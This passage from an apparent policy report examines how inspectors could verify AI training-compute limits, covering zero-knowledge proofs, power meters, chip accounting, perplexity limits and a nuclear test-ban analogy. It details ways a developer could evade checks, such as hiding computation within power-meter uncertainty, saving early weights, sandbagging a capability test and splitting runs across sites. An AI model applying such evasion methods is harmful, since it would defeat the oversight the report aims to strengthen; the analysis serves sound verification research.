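Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that each chip can prove about a million constraints per second, where a constraint is one small equation in the proof. They also assume that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total takes about 90 constraints. They say the true number could be anywhere from 50 to 150, and that the proving speed they assume may be optimistic. On these assumptions, a proof of one complete step would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost about $14,000. Even if proofs cost three times as much as expected, they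 would add only about 1% to the budget.

### What is still missing

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. They consider the greatest risk to be proving backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust the model's weights. They say at one point that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with a million or more parameters.

Nobody has proved backpropagation for a complete language model in the floating-point arithmetic that chips use. zkDL and Kaizen included backpropagation in their proofs for networks with 10 million parameters, and VeriLoRA included it for the fine-tuning of models with up to 13 billion. But these earlier systems proved a whole-number version, and VeriLoRA adjusted only a small add-on. If the floating-point version turns out to be impractical, the researchers expect to have to redesign the protocol.

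The data the taps capture are also hard to match to the developer's commitments. Chips send each other partial sums in pieces, rather than complete tables in a fixed order, and the arrangement depends on the settings of the communication software. Someone has to define a standard arrangement before an inspector can compare the two sets of fingerprints. The taps also miss data that stay within one server.

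Chips make about one undetected error per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so the example run of 4.4 million chip-hours would contain between 44 and 440. If the inspector picked a step with such an error, an honest developer could not reproduce its own results. With 1,000 sampled steps, the chance of picking at least one step with an error would be between 1% and 11%. The upper end is higher than the 5% rate of false flags in the strike calculation. The inspector could excuse an occasional mismatch, but a dishonest developer could then pass off deliberate changes as chip errors.

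The design also leaves out much of how developers now train their best models. It covers only pretraining, and only for dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Many leading models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few parts of the network. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion per token. Which parts a token passes through is determined only as the model runs, so the specification can't list every operation in advance.

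The design also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. After the example run, a developer could use another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning before reaching the threshold of 10^25. The counter would stay at 6.3 × 10^24 however much the developer used. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can extend the design to both cases and recommend starting with tasks a program can grade, such as mathematics and coding.

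Zero-knowledge proofs face a more basic limit when people or laboratory experiments grade the model's attempts. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no zero-knowledge method can cover every computation that depends on answers from an outside source. They also showed that a proof becomes possible if the source signs each answer. A developer could have its human graders sign their ratings, for example, but the inspector would have to trust the signers. A compute limit for pretraining avoids the problem because ordinary training arithmetic doesn't depend on outside answers.

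### What the proofs would still reveal

A zero-knowledge proof protects only what the developer keeps out of the public statement. In the June 2026 design, the public record includes the number of training steps and the training schedule, and the schedule could be a secret short enough to fit on a page. The length of the chain within each step shows how many layers the model has. An inspector could also estimate the model's size from the amount of storage the developer uses.

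The counter reveals the most. If the developer trained on 10,000 H100s and published its fingerprints and the count as it went, the counter would rise by 1.68 × 10^18 FLOP every 0.42 seconds, or 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Anyone who knew the usual speed of an H100 could work out that the developer was using about 10,000 of them. A rival who also knew the total number of steps could predict the day training would finish.

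Dividing the increase by 6 gives the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens per step. A competitor that guessed 4 million tokens per step would calculate that the model had 70 billion parameters. Pauses would show when the run had failed and how long repairs took, which a saboteur would also want to know.

The developer could avoid much of this by committing to the count instead of publishing it, and proving only that the hidden total was below the limit. It could also release each day's fingerprints together, though the inspector would then learn of a violation up to a day late, which is probably acceptable.

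The taps are harder to fix because they read the data itself as it passes between servers. In the strongest version of the design, the taps belong to the inspector. Yet the privacy analysis assumes that each tap uses a secret key the inspector doesn't know, since anyone with the key could test guesses about the traffic against the fingerprints. The developer and the inspector would therefore have to build the taps together and agree on who controls the key, and they would still have to trust the taps' chips even if the proofs don't require trust in anyone's chips.

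### Proving the result instead of the run

Some researchers avoid the computation needed to prove the training process by proving something about the finished model instead. Tan and colleagues' method shows that a model is close to the mathematically best one for its training data. The computation required doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but the method works only for convex problems, where any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall. Training a large neural network is not a convex problem.

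Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT works for language models. The inspector first chooses how to score the model, such as by how well it predicts the next token. The developer then commits to the weights before the inspector chooses the test texts, so the developer can't prepare the model for them. The developer runs the model on the texts and proves the model's score without revealing the weights, but must reveal the architecture.

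In tests on 512 tokens of text, the main operations took 41–59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times would not depend on how long training had lasted.

For the same reason, the proof can't show that a developer stayed under a training compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, and saves a copy of the weights when the total reaches 6.3 × 10^24. It could commit to the saved copy and prove that copy's score. The proof would be valid, and the inspector would learn nothing about the stronger model. Two developers can also reach the same score with very different amounts of compute if one has better methods or data.

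A score would be more useful if the threshold were based on a model's capabilities. Even then, a good score shows that a model is at least that capable, while a worried rival wants to know that it is no more capable. A developer could train a model to do badly on the test and then give a valid proof of its low score.

### Prospects for cheaper proofs

Faster hardware will help, but probably less than the speed records for individual operations suggest. Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems and found that no single operation takes most of the proving time in all of them. VeriLoRA, for example, spent 26% of its time opening commitments (proving that particular values match them) when it proved a fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. A chip that opened commitments instantly would make the whole proof only about 1.35 times as fast.

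Engineers have designed many accelerators for zero-knowledge proofs, mostly for uses other than machine learning. Of the 20 that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had results for machine learning, all on a type of network used mainly for images. A chip's memory can also matter more than its speed. Proving a fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model took 45 gigabytes of memory, so it couldn't run on a chip with 40 gigabytes, but it finished in less than six minutes on one with 80.

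LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so a developer can commit to them once and reuse the commitment at every step. This saving would not carry over to pretraining, where all the weights change at every step.

Changing the arithmetic is more promising. Xia and colleagues recommend number formats that suit both AI chips and proofs, such as 8-bit integers. They cite a company, Attestable, that reports proving the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on a single H100. That is about 20 times as fast as zkLLM, which was tested on a model less than half the size but on an older chip.

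Whole numbers would help with training too, because adding them in a different order doesn't change the result. The random-list check would work again, and inspectors would no longer be limited to checking a sample of entries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that no leading developer pretrains its models entirely in 8-bit whole numbers, though the industry is moving toward simpler formats. Switching would make a developer's proofs cheaper, but the developer would have to make sure the coarser arithmetic didn't produce a worse model.

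## What a valid proof leaves unproved

Even if proofs of training became free, the rival would still have to consider the runs that the developer had not declared.

Let u be the probability the rival assigns to an undeclared project above the threshold. The rival's initial 30% suspicion in the strike calculation could combine a 12.5% chance that a declared run crossed the threshold with a separate 20% chance of a hidden project. A perfect proof about the declared run removes only the first risk. With L = 10 and K = 2, the rival strikes whenever u is above 20%, so if u is 25%, the developer bears all the losses from disclosure and is still attacked. If L is 100, u has to be below 2% to prevent a strike.

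More proofs about declared runs won't help, because a violator with a hidden project could provide them too.

The calculation assumes that attacking the sites the rival knows about would stop the project it can't find. That is plausible if the hidden work shares staff, chips or buildings with the declared work. If the two are separate, the rival gains less by striking. With u at 0.25, it would strike only if it expected the attack to remove at least 80% of the danger.

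### Looking for undeclared chips

Baker and colleagues divide the search into two tasks. Inspectors must account for the use of every known data center and establish that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips.

Chip accounting starts at the factories, since few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from its manufacturer to a declared site and investigate any that went missing. The count has to be very accurate, because in a country with 4 million H100s, a 1% error would leave 40,000 chips unaccounted for, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a week. The developer would have to reveal its suppliers, its sites and how fast it was expanding.

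Using satellite images as evidence requires developers to disclose almost nothing more, because the rival can take the images without permission. How much they help depends on the threshold. The figures below are for a 90-day run on H100s at their usual training speed, with 1.4 kilowatts per chip to cover servers and cooling.

| Threshold | Chips needed | Electricity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
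| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

A site that draws 450 megawatts needs its own substation and a lot of cooling equipment, which analysts can spot from above. A site that draws 4.5 megawatts would be harder to identify, because many ordinary factories use that much.

Inspectors could visit suspicious buildings. Visits to buildings the developer doesn't own would burden it little, but the owners might be the armed forces or companies that haven't joined the agreement. Iraq obstructed inspectors at sites of this kind. A company can't offer such visits on its government's behalf, so much of u is outside its control.

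Whistleblower programs need no new technology. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden project has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% if 100 people know, but 33% if only 20 do. A rival that initially put the chance of a hidden project, u, at 30% and heard nothing would lower it to about 5% if the project needed 100 people. If it needed only 20, u would fall only to 22%, and the rival would still strike. Colleagues who are loyal or fear the same police force don't decide independently, so the real chances of a report are probably lower. Silence is also weak evidence if staff have no safe way to reach the inspectors.

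Such a program may also encourage employees to reveal trade secrets unrelated to a violation. Baker and colleagues would limit this by keeping reports private and narrow in scope.

Developers could also hide work at sites that inspectors know about by running it on the same chips as the declared work. Network taps could expose this but would capture sensitive data. A power meter outside the chips would reveal much less about the model, and the developer couldn't alter its readings through software.

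### How much work a power meter can miss

A meter measures energy, which inspectors would have to convert into a number of operations. This is difficult because the energy needed for one operation varies, and the developer controls most of the causes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work inspectors could miss.

The analysis assumes a perfect meter. It also assumes that the declared work really ran, which another method would have to confirm. Even under these assumptions, the developer can free up energy for hidden work in two ways. It can do the declared work with less energy than the inspector believes it used, or it can reduce the chip's idle power. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

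To put numbers on this, they ran tests on Nvidia A100 chips:

- They multiplied tables of numbers in 60 combinations of number format, values and memory location. The format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the values by 1.88 and the location by only 1.04.
- They measured idle power in five conditions. It ranged from 63 watts in a cold chip to 96 watts just after heavy work. Allowing for measurement error widened the gap from 33 to 41 watts.
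- They added hidden work to a fixed amount of declared work and measured the extra energy. The cheapest hidden operations used 8-bit numbers and cost about 0.51 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule).

The worst case arises when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the declared work accounts for 131 trillion. If the inspector knows the number format, each of these operations could have cost anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, a difference of 143 watts in total. The 41 watts of idle power bring the uncertainty to 184 watts. At 0.51 picojoules each, that pays for about 361 trillion hidden operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. (The figure can exceed 1 because the chip handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast.)

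This is an upper bound, and perhaps no real program could reach it, so Kimpson and colleagues tried an attack. Their honest run used values that take a lot of energy to process. Their dishonest run did the same number of declared operations on values that take less, and used the energy saved for hidden work. The two runs used equal energy, and the hidden work took up to 41% of the chip's capacity.

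The bound falls if the inspector knows more. The last column applies the bound to 10,000 A100s, assuming all the chips behave alike and 8-bit operations count toward the threshold.

| What the inspector knows, cumulatively | Hidden work, as a share of capacity | Time to hide 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 32 days |
| The chip's clock speed and the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 | 109 days |
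| That the hidden work costs as much energy as a real language model did in tests | 0.071 | 17 months |
| That the chip was in use throughout | 0.059 | 21 months |

At the 0.41 reached in the attack, hiding 10^25 operations would take about 90 days. The low figures at the bottom of the table depend on conditions that inspectors can't yet meet. Nobody has a deployable way to observe the clock speed independently, and without one, re-running the work still leaves a bound of about 1. The third row assumes something about what the developer is hiding. On the other hand, the hidden operations that used the fewest resources in the tests multiplied zeros, which is useless for training. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, as most training does, the first figure falls to 0.66.

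The tests covered one model of chip and used its built-in energy counter. A real meter on the power supply would also register cooling and conversion losses, making the inspector's task harder. Kimpson and colleagues offer no calculation for a whole data center. They think other sensors could help, such as an antenna that picks up the clock speed.

A meter alone will therefore do little to lower u at a busy site. It would be more useful alongside proof that the chips were running near capacity, because the bound falls to 0.2 when declared work takes up 90% of capacity. Training runs rarely use that much. The H100 rate in these examples is about 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak, close to where the bound is highest, although a hidden program could use only some of the remaining time.

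### Whether training compute still tracks danger

If inspectors could rule out undeclared runs, they would know how much compute the developer had used, but not what its models can do, which is the rival's concern. Baker and colleagues treat choosing a rule that addresses the real danger as a separate problem from checking compliance with that rule.

Better algorithms weaken the connection between training compute and capability. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research. Since June, Anthropic has favored a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead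 of 10^26.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for agreements based on compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithms on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training needs fewer chips than expected, unmonitored clusters could soon be large enough too. Another commenter replied that the disclosure covers only most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more chips.

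Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would let a developer's proof rule out more of the dangerous models. But a violation would then take fewer chips and be easier to hide, so the rival would have more reason to suspect an undeclared model.

A limit on total compute can include reinforcement learning, but much of that training consists of generating answers, which is also what chips do when they serve customers. A developer could therefore label some of its training as customer traffic, and inspectors would have to look at the traffic to find out.

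A limit on training also doesn't cover the compute used to run the model. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Running it for a year on 10,000 H100s at the same speed would take 20 times as much. The developer could use that compute for longer reasoning, or for thousands of copies doing AI research, and none of it would count toward the limit. For a rival worried about an "intelligence recursion", this may matter more than the training run.

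A developer can evade a limit that inspectors apply to each site separately by splitting a run among several sites. Four data centers could each contribute 3 × 10^24 FLOP to one model and pass, although the total is 1.2 × 10^25. Training across distant sites is easier than it used to be. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small models on separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual. If groups training the example model exchanged 140 gigabytes once an hour, they would need a connection of only about 300 megabits per second. The limit therefore has to apply to each model, which requires a record of the weights as they move between sites, and one undeclared site would leave that record incomplete.

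### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure closer to what a model can do, and use it in shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they call the loss, and they measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

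Pachocki expects major new capabilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural. According to Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

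A perplexity limit would catch a developer that used better algorithms to train a stronger model with the same compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR's staff who, for this reason, considered perplexity a much better basis for a limit than compute alone.

Perplexity scores from different companies need some conversion before they can be compared, because they depend on how each model splits words into tokens. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although it has predicted the word equally well. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing unadjusted scores would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. OpenAI staff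 answered that the adjustment is easy.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) described these drawbacks in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

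Kaplan's first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a combined measure of capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored only 127 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap from 19 open-weight models. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal perplexity, compared with 13.3 among the best open models. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a limit gave companies more reason to improve their models in other ways.

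Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones probably exist.

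The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as a first step, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance.

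### Which measure reveals the least

Proving a perplexity score with a system such as zkLLMPoT takes fairly little compute, but the proof can't show that the developer hasn't hidden a better model or made this one look worse than it is. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to check for this by reading the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps by training the model further to bring out abilities the developer suppressed. The algorithms and datasets are among the secrets a developer most wants to protect.

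| Measure | What it misses | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Better algorithms, compute spent in use | A count of operations, which can stay hidden behind a verdict |
| Perplexity | Reinforcement learning | A score on shared test texts, plus algorithms and data to rule out tricks |
| Capability after training | Abilities that the model conceals or the tests don't cover | Use of the finished model |
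| Speed-up of AI research | Little in principle, but it is hard to measure | Internal records and staff interviews |

Training compute reveals the least. It is also limited by the chips a developer has, so inspectors can bound how much compute any missing chips could have supplied. They can't similarly bound the perplexity of a model they have never seen. A developer could reasonably offer a proof about compute first and add capability tests by a trusted intermediary if the rival remained worried.

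The recent disclosures also give some evidence of what developers lose by disclosing. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, and McCandlish accepted a similar disadvantage in disclosing Anthropic's compute figures. Both companies disclosed this information without any threat of sabotage. For most models, McCandlish gave only an upper limit, which is close to what a verdict would reveal. Nobody outside Anthropic has proof that this limit is correct.

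### Evidence that arrives too late

If the developer proves its total at the end of a run, the rival learns of a violation only after the weights exist. By then the developer could have copied them to other sites, and no inspection could confirm that every copy was gone.

Ten thousand H100s add about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day to a training run. If the inspector learns of a violation a week late, the run is already 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP over the threshold. If reports come every three months, the excess could reach 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times a threshold of 10^25.

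The two sides can allow for this by setting the threshold below the level the rival considers dangerous. Suppose that level is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rival needs 14 days to receive the evidence, argue about it and act. A developer with 10,000 chips could add 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the threshold should be no higher than about 1.5 × 10^25. A developer with 100,000 chips could add 4.8 × 10^25, more than twice the dangerous level, so no threshold would be low enough. The rival would need to know in advance what the chips were going to be used for.

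Unused training methods shorten the warning further. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company under a limit can keep improving its methods without applying them. If it then broke the limit, or if someone stole the methods, progress could catch up quickly. Inspectors who count operations would have seen nothing unusual beforehand.

Early warning can partly make up for a high u. With the numbers used so far, if u remains at 30% after a perfect proof, the rival can still hold back as long as it expects to find at least 42% of hidden projects in time to stop them, again at a cost of 2. A developer could therefore gain more from frequent, rough evidence than from a flawless proof at the end of the year.

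Amodei has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Inspectors could use that time to check the developer's records, but the wait would not delay a hidden project.

### Three inspections or seven

Somebody still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about this when they negotiated a nuclear test ban. Seismometers could detect most underground explosions but couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. It first asked for about 20 visits a year, then came down to seven, while the Soviet Union offered three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, suspected the visits were for spying and believed an American negotiator had already indicated that a few would be enough.

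An invented example shows how much could depend on the difference. Suppose the Soviet Union has 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of them would be hidden tests if it were cheating, and a visit always reveals whether a tremor was a test. Seven random visits would have a 55% chance of finding at least one test, and three would have a 28% chance. A government that initially saw a 30% chance of cheating would lower its estimate to 16% after seven visits that found nothing, but only to 24% after three. If it could tolerate a 20% chance, as the rival does in the strike calculation, seven visits would be enough and three would not.

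A more frightened government, with L at 100, would need 22 visits. A seismologist could calculate the chance of detection but couldn't tell a president how bad a secret Soviet test would be. American officials disagreed about that among themselves, and a treaty also had to satisfy the Senate.

The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor without visiting the other. Testing moved underground, where states have since carried out well over a thousand explosions.

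An agreement on AI could have a similar gap. If governments can't agree on inspections, they might limit only the runs they can detect from outside, such as a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP that draws 450 megawatts. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of that compute.
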